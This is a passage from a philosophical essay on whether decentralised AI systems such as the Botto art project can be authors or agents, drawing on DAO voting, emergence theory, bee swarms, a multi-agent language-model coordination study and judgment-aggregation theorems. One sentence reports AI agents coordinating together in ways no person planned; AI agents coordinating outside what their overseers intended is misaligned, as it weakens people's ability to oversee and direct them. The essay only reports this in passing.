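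The machine does less of the selecting than this may suggest. In 2022 the taste model cut 4,000 pictures to 350, a factor of about 11, and the voters cut 350 to one. Hudson now puts the weekly output at around 70,000 pictures. MannyBotto's *BIP-98*, another 2026 proposal, says more than 1,000 of them reach the voters and suggests reducing that to 512. At 1,000, the taste model narrows the field by a factor of about 70 and the voters by 1,000. The taste model has also learned from earlier votes. But the voters only choose pictures, which is not the same as composing them.

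### Does diffuse feedback make Botto the author?

Hudson argues that Botto is an author because so many people guide it. In Verse's *A(I) Multidisciplinary Artist*, he criticises other AI artists whose style one person chose, since their work carries that person's "creative fingerprint". He considers the crowd's feedback to Botto "diffuse enough that Botto is the primary author". Klingemann and colleagues similarly hold that voting doesn't violate Botto's agency or make it the tool of a single human artist.

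This argument goes from "no single human author" to "Botto" without ruling out that the crowd might be the author, or that nobody is. Spreading influence over more people reduces each person's share but not the total. If one person's choices account for 80% of how a picture looks, and 5,000 people then take over those choices in equal parts, each accounts for 0.016%, but together they still account for 80%.

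A better argument for Botto would be that learning from an audience doesn't make the audience the author. A comedian who tries out jokes and keeps the ones that get laughs has written her own act, whether she tries them in small clubs or only on her husband. She is its author because she writes the jokes and decides how to respond to the laughter. She can keep a joke that never gets a laugh if she thinks it is good. Botto has had no such choice about its main weekly work, which is the picture with the most votes. If a contract obliged the comedian to perform whichever jokes the audience voted for, she would still have written them, but her claim to be the author of the act would be weaker.

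Botto's feedback may not be very widely spread either. Fortune (2023) reported that people who hold more tokens also have more say over changes to Botto itself. Hudson told Verse at the end of 2024 that about 25,000 people held the token, but he told Sleek that only one or two hundred usually vote in a given week. He also called the DAO a plutocratic system. The art critic Estorick (2026) sees a tension between crypto art's democratic hopes and the "plutocratic potential" of votes that people can buy, and considers Botto's agency "entangled with human desire".

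Members of the DAO have the same worry. According to MannyBotto's *BIP-95*, a large enough holder can effectively decide the week's winner by putting all their voting points on one picture. The holder of 40 votes in a hundred was in much the same position. *BIP-95* would have limited each account to 100,000 points per picture, but its page lists it as defeated in a vote at the end of May 2026. The DAO counts votes on proposals in tokens too, so large holders could have helped to defeat a limit on themselves. Members did pass MannyBotto's *BIP-97*, which lets owners of several tokens called Pipes combine their voting points. MannyBotto's *BIP-103*, from June, concerns access passes that had increased the supply of voting points without the DAO's approval.

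*BIP-100* proposes letting holders lend their points to pools of other voters, such as art schools, to protect "the integrity of Botto's authorship", which it says large holders threaten if they overuse their power. It adds that many of them have held back, though some still dump large blocks of votes on a picture. It is hard to believe that Botto's authorship depends on voting being diffuse, because Botto would then switch between being an artist and a tool depending on whether the large holders showed restraint that week, even though its software did exactly the same thing throughout.

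The DAO has begun to test a different basis for the claim. In May, its members voted unanimously for MannyBotto's *BIP-96*, under which Botto makes its own weekly choice from the twenty most popular pictures and publishes a reason. For one three-month period this choice is only an experiment, and the picture with the most votes still goes to auction. BottoDAO notes that Botto had already chosen an extra work at the end of an earlier period. The new test could show whether Botto's preferences consistently differ from the voters', which would be more relevant to the claim than how many people vote. But Botto would still be choosing from a list made by the voters, using a taste model that had learned from them, and the DAO would still decide whether to let it go on choosing.

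The answer also depends on what "Botto" refers to. In a project that ran into 2025, Botto wrote about 6,500 small programs that draw pictures, revising them in response to comments. The DAO and Botto then chose the final 22, which included six of Botto's top choices. Its makers told Verse that individual "human fingerprints were clearly visible" in the work, and that they had begun to think of Botto as an "entire creative ecosystem". The auction house Phillips now describes Botto as the software, the DAO and the token together. People can use the name that way, but then the voters are part of Botto, and calling Botto the author no longer means that the software made the picture independently of them.

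The makers, Klingemann and colleagues, recognise some of the danger. They warn in an appendix that calling a machine an agent can obscure the large human role in a system and reduce the credit people give to the humans involved.

### Paths that nobody planned

Estorick found that the pictures that won in Botto's first year, 52 in all, came to use a narrower range of colours and to show fewer human figures and more animals and other nonhuman forms. No voter seems to have proposed any of these changes, so one might describe them as Botto's own artistic development.

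In a 1967 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek borrowed a phrase from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson for things that are "the results of human action but not of human design". Hayek thought that people tend to sort everything into natural or designed, and so overlook languages, markets and customs, which come from what people do although nobody planned them. He had earlier given the example of footpaths in wild country. The first walkers each look for the easiest way through. Each use makes a route a little easier to walk, so the next person is more likely to take it, and eventually there is a clear track that no one set out to make.

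Botto's feedback works in a similar way. If voters slightly prefer animals to people, the software learns to offer more animals, more animals win, and the preference becomes a style. No artist, human or otherwise, has to plan it. Fifty-two pictures are too few to separate the effect of voting from the limitations of the image models, and Estorick thinks both played a part.

In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), Hayek argued that the way a market distributes income is neither just nor unjust because nobody distributes it, and that a society, as distinct from its government, can't act for a particular purpose. On his view, people who ask why society treats them badly are mistaking a process for a person. Critics of Hayek reply that governments choose the rules of markets and can foresee roughly who will lose. The same reply applies to Botto, because Klingemann built the feedback loop on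 purpose. He is a little like a university that sows grass between its buildings, waits to see where students walk, and then paves those routes. The university planned to have paths, but the students determined the routes by walking them, without anyone planning the overall layout.

### When do contributors become coauthors?

Philosophers of film have thought a good deal about works with many makers, because a film may have hundreds. Berys Gaut argued in 1997 that most films have several authors, because actors, composers and camera operators make artistic contributions that the director can't fully control. He compared the result to a jazz performance. In his view, a film's authors don't have to agree. Spike Lee, who directed *Do the Right Thing*, thought of the pizzeria owner as a racist, but Danny Aiello, who played him, did not. The character is more complicated as a result.

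Others require more. Paisley Livingston holds that coauthors must intend to make the work together, with plans that fit one another and some awareness of each other's intentions. He accepts that a film whose makers only pursued their own conflicting aims might have no author. Paul Sellors (2007) requires a collective intention, the kind expressed by "we are making this film" rather than "I am doing my bit". Sondra Bacharach and Deborah Tollefsen (2010) distinguish coauthors from mere contributors by joint commitment. Coauthors have committed themselves as a body to producing the work, and each would let the others down by walking away. A colleague whose comment improves a paper has contributed without making that commitment.

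The Ouija players might count as coauthors on a generous reading of Gaut, since HENRY came from both of them. The stricter theories would probably exclude them because, although they agreed to play, they never intended to write HENRY, and the game requires each of them not to push. So the message has two authors or none, depending on the theory, and the board is not its author on any theory.

Botto's voters are also doubtful coauthors of any one picture. Each voter chooses between two images that already exist, and may never learn who else chose the same one. The DAO as a whole does seem to have a joint commitment, but an odd one, because its members have committed themselves to someone else being the artist. In the BottoDAO statement of principles, they look forward to Botto becoming "a fully autonomous and immortal artist". That commitment alone can't settle who the author is, just as a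 ghostwriter's promise of silence doesn't make the celebrity the writer of the book.

These theories help the test less than they seem to. The stricter ones require authors to have intentions, plans or commitments. That rules out most of the people around Botto, which seems to favour the software, but the software would have to meet the same requirement. A looser standard that counted any substantial contribution, whether or not the contributor intended anything, would more easily include the software, but it would also include Klingemann, the large token holders, and perhaps the artists whose pictures trained the image models. Defenders of the test would have to apply the strict standard to people and the loose one to machines, which seems hard to justify.

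### One picture, three roles

In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that help to explain why "whose words are these?" can have several correct answers. The animator physically produces the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to them. In an ordinary conversation, one person fills all three roles. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for the president, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the president is the principal. In a ventriloquist's act, the performer is both animator and author, but the audience pretends that the opinions are the dummy's.

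*Asymmetrical Liberation* (2021) is one of Botto's first 52 works. Estorick sees in it Christ's Descent from the Cross, in a digital version of sixteenth-century Mannerism. The image model, running on rented or borrowed computers, was the animator, since it set the colour of each pixel.

Goffman's author is much harder to find. The prompt was probably a random combination of words. The image model produced the composition, presumably based on religious paintings in its training data. The taste model selected the image from thousands, and the voters selected it from hundreds. Quite possibly, nobody thought of the Descent from the Cross until the picture existed and somebody noticed the resemblance.

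If the picture has a principal, it is the DAO. Its members presented the picture as a finished work, sold it and decided what to do with the money. A living painter who thought it copied her canvas would have complained to them or to Klingemann. But none of them was committed to any religious view the picture might express, so in that respect it may have no principal.

The test's second premise, that nobody is in sole control, is mostly about Goffman's author. It could be true while people are still the principal, just as a statement is still the president's when a speechwriter composed every word. So the conclusion that "its outputs are its own" could mean either that the system composed them or that it stands behind them.

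### Speaking for someone else

The philosopher Philip Nickel makes a similar division for machines in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. He separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what someone does by uttering it, such as promising or warning. He thinks a machine can be causally responsible for content. For example, Google Maps can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered. The designer of a thermometer knows what it will show at any given temperature, but nobody at Google could work out the directions just by knowing the two cities.

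Unpredictability isn't enough for Nickel, though. The machine must produce the content itself, by drawing inferences and putting words together. It must also deliver the message and generally respond to what is relevant and true. Nickel even requires that the machine could be insincere, meaning that its message could depart by design from the standard it is supposed to meet. Directions would be insincere in this sense if engineers took money from a coffee chain to send drivers past its shops. These requirements separate a navigation system from a Ouija board, whose pointer draws no inferences and so fails the first requirement, however surprising its messages are.

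Nickel wrote in 2013 about programs that mostly filled gaps in ready-made sentences. Current language models combine information far more freely, so his case for machine-made content is stronger now. He was more cautious about force. He considered it absurd to hold a computer to a promise, and thought that responsibility for its output lies with a person, a company or nobody. To avoid leaving nobody responsible, he proposed treating the machine as a proxy. If Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy flour and leaves the brand to her, she makes a real choice, but questions about the purchase go to Bart. Nickel argued that courts and customs can also make an airline answerable when its booking system sells tickets at last week's prices, even if the airline says that it never intended those prices and that no one is bound by them.

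On this view, a system could compose its outputs while someone else made the assertion or promise. But Lisa is both an agent and a proxy, so speaking on someone's behalf can't prevent a machine from being an agent.

The communication scholar François Cooren argues in *Pragmatism as ventriloquism* (2016) that everybody who speaks is partly a ventriloquist and partly a dummy. One of his examples comes from Ronald Arnett, whose young son asked whether Arnett would always be his friend. Arnett heard himself reply that he would, until the day he had to give up being a friend in order to be a father. He later realized that these had been his own father's words. In a way, his father was speaking through him without ever having intended it. But Arnett was also responding to his son, and Cooren warns against reducing him to a mouthpiece. If every speaker draws on parents, books and colleagues, then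 a system needn't be free of other people's voices to speak for itself, since people couldn't meet that standard either.

Cooren extends the idea to objects. When Joseph turns down a friend's dinner invitation and points to the pile of essays on his desk, Cooren holds that the pile tells the friend Joseph is busy. The critic John Barnden objected that a ventriloquist's dummy only appears to speak, and that producing the sounds of speech is crucially different from speaking. Cooren replied that by "saying" something he means making a difference that people can interpret, as a stop sign does.

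In that sense, a Ouija board and a thermometer also speak. Cooren can legitimately use the word this way, but it then no longer distinguishes acting from merely having effects. The test requires Barnden's distinction. Arnett's case doesn't depend on the wider meaning. Although he had borrowed the words, he was speaking and not just making the sounds, because he understood what his son was asking and would have said something else if the boy had asked for a bicycle.

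## What does emergence add to the case for agency?

Kogan compares Abraham with termite mounds and beehives, which suggests another argument that doesn't depend on dividing up the credit for a picture. If a separate intelligence really had emerged from the contributors' actions, it could be the picture's author even though none of them was. But it is hard to infer such an intelligence merely from the fact that the output is a non-linear function of what everyone does.

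Some of the argument's appeal may come from the word "autonomy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the general notion of emergence combines dependence with autonomy. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a tornado, which consists of air and water but whose overall behaviour seems autonomous with respect to the molecules. "Autonomy" here describes how a whole relates to its parts. Even a tornado has it, so it falls far short of governing oneself by one's own aims.

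### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts, together with the starting point and any outside influences, but can be derived from them only by simulation, which means working through the changes step by step. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute. Yet nobody knows a way to tell from the rule whether a certain pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, will grow for ever, except to run it and watch. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

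On Bedau's definition, even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps, so the need for simulation doesn't come from human ignorance. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that emergence also requires the large-scale pattern to be compressible, meaning that someone could describe it more briefly than by listing every detail.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls something strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red. Others doubt that anything is strongly emergent. Bedau found one version, in which the whole has an irreducible power to influence its own parts, "uncomfortably like magic".

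Kogan's own argument rules out strong emergence for Abraham's pictures. If the output is a function of the contributors' actions, then anyone who knew the function and every contribution could work out the picture. Keeping the model's weights secret would make this impossible in practice, but not in principle. If Abraham had experiences, they might be strongly emergent on Chalmers's view, but non-linearity would be no evidence that it had any.

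That leaves weak emergence, which is real but very common. A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another. If you push it gently, it sways in an almost linear way and is easy to predict. If you lift it high and let go, it tumbles wildly, and tiny differences in the starting position soon matter a great deal. If those differences grow tenfold every second, an error of a millionth of a degree becomes a whole degree after six seconds. The pendulum's motion is now non-linear and unpredictable, but nobody would think that lifting it higher had given it an intention.

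The weather is unpredictable for the same reason, and it resembles a decentralised system more closely because it has many interacting parts and nothing in charge. A storm can keep its shape for days while the air in it is constantly replaced, yet it isn't trying to do anything.

Kogan might reply that what matters is whether a system surprises the people who built it. In notes from 1990 that he included in the 2002 paper, Chalmers similarly suggested that emergence happens when a system designed on certain principles turns out to have interesting properties that weren't among the designer's goals. One of his examples, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer that becomes overloaded at around 35 users although nobody wrote the number 35 into its design. This may describe well how Abraham could surprise Kogan. But the computer didn't decide to slow down at 35 users, so a designer's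 lack of intention is no reason to think that the system intended the result.

### Do the parts leave the whole anything to do?

Agents make things happen, so if a decentralised system is an agent, the system as a whole must be able to cause things. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that wholes of this kind cause nothing that their parts don't already cause. His main target was nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states but are not identical to them. In *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999), he treated the belief in emergent properties as a form of the same view. Here is a simple version of his argument, applied to thirst.

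1. Your thirst depends on your brain, in the sense that it couldn't have been different unless something physical had been different too.
2. When you reach for a glass of water, that movement has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state on which your thirst depends.
3. If one property is sufficient to cause an effect, no distinct property that depends on it also causes that effect.
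4. So unless your thirst simply is the brain state, it doesn't cause you to reach for the glass.

The third step is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the exclusion problem the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism. If you replace the mind with a swarm and the neurons with bees, it seems that only the bees do anything.

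List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being sufficient for an effect isn't the same as causing it. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for him not to get pregnant, but it isn't the cause, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without it either. On their account, a cause has to make a difference to its effect. *F* makes a difference to *G* if, in all relevantly similar situations, *G* is present whenever *F* is present and absent whenever *F* is absent.

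They apply this to an example from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else, and it pecks at a crimson target. The crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, but it fails the second condition, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Redness meets both conditions, so the more general property is the cause and the more specific one isn't.

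The same may be true of intentions. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech used the average firing rates of neurons in monkeys' brains to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. They were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different patterns of individual firing produce the same average. If one exact pattern hadn't occurred, another pattern encoding the same intention probably would have, and the monkey would still have reached for the same target. So List and Menzies conclude that the intention, rather than the exact pattern, made the difference to what the monkey did.

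The cause can also be at the lower level. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, the crimson, not the redness, would cause it to peck. In some systems both levels make a difference. List and Menzies therefore think one has to look at each system to find out which levels its causes are at.

Kim thought instead that a cause must produce its effect, not merely make a difference to it. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to their account and offers a rival one, which casts doubt on their claim that the exclusion principle fails for causes that make a difference. But even if Kim is right, his argument applies equally to people and decentralised systems. Someone who keeps human thoughts as causes by identifying them with brain states can do the same for a swarm's decision by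 identifying it with what the bees do.

Difference-making can also help find a hidden operator. Suppose a DAO with 101 equal voters pays an artist after 70 vote yes. It would have paid if a different 70 had voted yes, and it wouldn't have paid without a majority, so the majority made the difference. Now suppose the program secretly counts only the founder's vote, which the others usually copy. Payments would still usually follow majorities, but the founder's vote would make the difference.

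All this allows for group agents, but it doesn't show that any particular system is one. When a tyre bursts because the pressure inside is too high, the exact positions of the air molecules don't matter. By List and Menzies's standard, the cause is therefore a property of the air as a whole, but nobody thinks that the air has acted.

### How a swarm chooses a home

Kogan's comparison with beehives is better than his point about non-linearity, because honeybees collectively do something that looks very much like deciding. When a colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with roughly ten thousand workers, who cluster on a branch. A few hundred of the workers scout for a new home, ideally a roomy hollow with a small entrance, and the queen has no part in the choice. The choice matters because a colony in too small a hollow can't store enough honey for the winter.

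A scout who finds a promising hollow inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site, and the length of each waggle gives the distance. The better the site, the more times she repeats the dance. Other scouts follow her directions, inspect the site and dance for it if they like it. Each scout dances less after every return trip and eventually stops, so support for a poor site tends to die out before it can build up. Most scouts inspect only one site, so hardly any single bee compares sites, but the swarm as a whole does.

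When a quorum of scouts, perhaps twenty or thirty, are at one site together, they return to the swarm without waiting for all the scouts to agree. They make a high-pitched piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. In *Quorum Sensing During Nest-Site Selection by Honeybee Swarms* (2004), Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this by putting five good nest boxes close together where there would normally be one. The scouts spread out over the five boxes, so a quorum took longer to gather at any of them, and the swarms were slower to start piping and take off.

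A swarm could get stuck if two sites were equally good. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied how bees avoid this by offering swarms two identical nest boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with yellow paint and those at the other with pink, and filmed the dancers. Scouts sometimes butt a dancer with their heads while giving a short buzz, known as a stop signal, which makes her more likely to stop dancing. While the swarm was still deciding, the dancers for each box received these signals mainly from scouts who had visited the other box.

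Seeley and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out what these signals achieve. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts supporting each of two equally good sites, and let *u* be the share supporting neither. Supporters recruit uncommitted scouts at rate *r* and give up of their own accord at rate *g*. In the model, the lead of one site over the other changes at the rate

(*r* × *u* − *g*) × (*A* − *B*).

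Stop signals don't appear in this formula because each side stops the other equally often, even when one side is larger. Ten scouts meeting twenty dancers have as many encounters as twenty scouts meeting ten dancers. But the signals return scouts to the uncommitted pool, which makes *u* larger. With made-up rates of *r* = 1 and *g* = 0.25, a small lead grows only if more than 25% of the scouts are uncommitted. If uncommitted scouts also discover each site for themselves at a rate of 0.05, an evenly divided swarm without stop signals settles at about 22% uncommitted, so any small lead shrinks and the deadlock continues. With stop signals at a rate of 1, it settles at about 45%, and a small lead grows until one site wins. If scouts stopped dancers regardless of which site they danced for, the leading side would lose more supporters and the deadlock would continue.

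The bees' interactions are non-linear, like the pendulum's, but they usually lead to a good home. In *Nest-Site Selection in Honey Bees* (2001), Seeley and Susannah Buhrman gave swarms a choice between one excellent box and four mediocre ones, and the swarms chose the excellent box in four trials out of five. Five trials are not many, but picking at random would produce a result at least that good less than 1% of the time. When one site is clearly better, it doesn't matter much which scout finds what first, whereas in a chaotic system small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes. This suggests that unpredictability is the wrong thing to look for in an agent, because if you know what someone wants, you can often predict where she will end up without knowing how she will get there.

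Water also ends up in much the same place by different routes, but it stays in the first hollow it can't flow out of. A swarm can pass over an acceptable site because its scouts have found a better one a mile away. Unlike the weather, a swarm can also make mistakes, because its dances stand for places that are out of sight. If somebody removes a box while scouts are advertising it, the recruits will find nothing there and won't dance for it, which lets the swarm correct the mistake.

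Whether this is enough for agency depends on what agency requires, but it is a much better reason to call a swarm an agent than the absence of a controller. The researchers had considerable control over these swarms, since they could usually bring one to a chosen spot by putting the best box there. The swarm still made the decision, and the method worked because the swarm could tell a good box from a mediocre one.

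### Ten language models guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked whether groups of language-model agents can be more than collections of individuals. He had ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's numbers or find out how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

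Agents trying to reach a target total can miss it repeatedly if they all adjust in the same way. If the target is 100 and ten agents each say 20, the total is 200. If they all then drop to 5, the total is 50, and the group can keep overshooting and undershooting. It helps if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

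Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. A staircase light often has two switches, one upstairs and one downstairs, and flipping either one changes the light. You need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the light is on, so all the information is synergistic. In other cases, some of the information is redundant, meaning that either source alone provides it, or unique to one source. One of Riedl's tests measured how much information two agents' current numbers jointly gave about their next numbers that neither gave alone. Another checked whether the group's current error predicted its next error better than the individual agents' numbers did when their separate contributions were added up.

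Both tests found synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On the second test, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result was highly significant, but it depends on slight tendencies across hundreds of groups.

The instruction to think about the others had a clearer effect. The numbers of three agents taken together helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition. The agents also differed from one another more consistently, with some regularly giving higher or lower numbers. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of individuals into a collective. Yet the evidence for synergy on the second test was weakest in this condition, perhaps because the measure falls when agents share the same information. The numbers of three agents also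 predicted the error no better than those of the best two among them, so the groups' stability seems to have come mostly from agents aligning with one another.

The three conditions also did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl found similar signs of synergy with three other capable models, while a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate. These results all come from a single guessing game.

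Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, since it also arises in very simple systems. The staircase light has as much synergy as two switches can have, and it isn't an agent. Even linear systems can produce synergy. If you toss two coins and count the heads, the count contains 1.5 bits of information. Each coin alone gives you half a bit about the count, so at least half a bit is available only from the two together. Counting heads is just addition, so the program that averages people's choices of brightness also produces synergy.

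The measure also depends on the researcher's choices. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. But they acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or over what period. The parts of a language model could be its neurons or its layers, for example, and a result for one needn't hold for the other. The choice of outcome is especially important for agency. Riedl had given the agents a target, so he could test whether a group's behaviour carried information about hitting it. The experiment could show how well a group pursued that aim, but not whether a group could have an aim that nobody had given it.

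Agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a large number of AI agents that had acted together in ways no person had planned. But unplanned coordination among agents doesn't have to be the work of a further agent. People walking in both directions along a busy pavement often sort themselves into lanes without anyone organising it, and the crowd they form has no destination of its own, even though each person in it does.

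## Can many separate votes form one point of view?

A crowd on a pavement has no aims of its own, but people often say that a company wants higher profits or that a court considers a contract valid. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that such claims can be literally true. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on those goals according to its representations. For example, if you want tea and believe there is some in the kitchen, you go to the kitchen. If you also believed there was no tea in the house, you would have reason both to go and not to go.

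An agent's attitudes have to fit together well enough to guide what it does, though they needn't be perfectly coherent, since people hold inconsistent beliefs and still act. Groups that decide by voting can find this hard. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to spend less on everything else. Unless the party is willing to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to spending less, but most members may oppose that.

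### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three people run an art fund and are considering a sculptor. Let *p* be "her work is good enough" and *q* be "the fund can afford her". They agree that they will commission her only if both are true.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The fund holds, by two votes to one each time, that the sculptor is good enough, that it can afford her, and that she is not both good enough and affordable. This happens because different pairs of people form the majorities on quality and affordability, and only Ana belongs to both.

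The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986. They focused on courts, where a defendant may be liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922. List and Pettit call the problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that discusses connected questions and tries to reach a view on all of them.

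This inconsistency need not be rare. If the three members toss separate coins to decide about *p* and *q*, their majorities will be inconsistent 6 times in 64, or about 9% of the time. With 101 members, the figure rises to 25%. If each of the 101 instead has a 60% chance of accepting *p* and, independently, a 60% chance of accepting *q*, the figure is about 96%, because majorities usually accept each claim but only about 36% of members accept both. The problem mostly disappears when support for each claim is well above 71%, since most members then accept both. Real members' opinions are not independent in this way, so these figures only illustrate how much the risk can vary.

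### The impossibility theorems

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while keeping certain attractive features of majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*". It has three conditions on the rule:

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
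- **Anonymity.** If members swap their sets of judgments with one another, the group's judgments stay the same. Nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The other three conditions define what it is for a set of judgments to be rational, and List and Pettit apply them to the group as well as to its members:

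- **Completeness.** For every proposition under consideration, the group accepts either it or its negation.
- **Consistency.** The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- **Deductive closure.** The group accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from others it accepts.

No rule meets all six conditions, as the art fund shows. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the fund accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two people accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept the negation of "*p* and *q*", so the fund must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because *p* and *q* together entail "*p* and *q*". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*", but *p* follows from this, so it must accept *p* too. For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add members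 in pairs, one who accepts both *p* and *q* and one who rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. In an even-numbered group, "*p* and *q*" can tie with its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and any other voting rule that meets the three conditions.

Anonymity is a strong requirement, and many DAOs don't meet it because their members hold different numbers of votes. But weakening it doesn't help much. Pauly and van Hees (2006), in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, extended the theorem by replacing anonymity with the much weaker condition that nobody is a dictator, meaning a member whose judgments the group adopts whatever the others think. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved a more general result. If the questions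 are suitably linked, any rule that satisfies universal domain, systematicity and collective rationality must be a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship, in which the group always adopts the opposite of one member's judgments.

The art fund's questions are linked in the right way. They rule out an inverse dictatorship, leaving only dictatorship, because a group that reversed Ben's judgments would reject *p* while accepting "*p* and *q*".

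Dietrich and List also considered a weaker condition than systematicity, called independence. The group's judgment on each proposition still depends only on members' judgments about it, but the group can use different rules for different propositions. If the rule must also respect unanimous judgments, only dictatorships remain, but this holds only when the questions are more tightly linked than the art fund's. Rankings of three or more options are linked tightly enough, and Dietrich and List used them to derive a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining preferences.

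The art fund could satisfy independence by giving every member a veto. It would accept each of *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*" only if all three members accepted it, and would otherwise accept its negation. In the table's case, the fund would reject all three claims, which is coherent, and it would have no dictator. But any member who rejected both *p* and *q* would alone settle the group's view on all three claims, so this rule would fail Kogan's requirement that no participant can fix the output.

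These results create a problem for the "no ventriloquist" test. A group whose members vote on linked questions one at a time, by the same rule, can guarantee a coherent view only by letting one member decide everything. To guarantee a coherent view without one person controlling its output, a group has to give up something else.

A pivotal voter isn't necessarily a dictator. In the DAO whose largest holder has 40 of the 100 votes, that holder might accept both *p* and *q* while 11 small holders accept only *p* and another 11 accept only *q*. Both claims would then pass with exactly the 51 votes they need, but "*p* and *q*" would fail with 40. The large holder's votes are decisive for each claim, yet they aren't enough to make the DAO accept the conclusion that follows from both. A holder with 51 votes could make it do so, and the DAO's views would then be exactly as coherent as that holder's.

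### What a group can give up

List and Pettit consider relaxing each of the six conditions. A group can do without universal domain if its members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority will always agree with the person in the middle, so the group will be as coherent as that person is. The person in the middle isn't a dictator, because who stands there depends on everyone's opinions. Discussion might bring a group closer to this order, but no voting rule can guarantee it.

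A group can also give up completeness and hold no view on questions that divide it. If there are three propositions, it can accept only those that more than two-thirds of members accept. It will then never accept *p*, *q* and the negation of "*p* and *q*" together, because if fewer than a third of members rejected each one, at least one member would accept all three, which no rational member does. But with ten propositions, more than 90% of members would have to accept each one. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs this much agreement may be unable to get anything done.

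Giving up anonymity means giving someone authority, as companies do with their directors. They may need to step in only when members' judgments conflict, and shareholders can revolt against them. This is practical, but it brings back some of the control that builders of decentralised systems want to remove. Groups can also tolerate contradictions or ignore what follows from their judgments, though List and Pettit doubt that such judgments could guide action.

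Some logicians have tried changing the logic instead. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites a result by Porello that majority voting is consistent under some non-classical logics, and one by Wen that the impossibility persists in others. But changing the logic wouldn't lower the sculptor's fee, so the group would still face the same practical problem.

The remaining option is to give up systematicity by treating some questions as more basic than others. In a premise-based procedure, members vote only on the basic questions, and the group accepts whatever follows from the results. The art fund would vote on *p* and *q*, accept both, and commission the sculptor. Its views would be coherent and no member would be a dictator, but it would accept "*p* and *q*" although two of its three members reject it.

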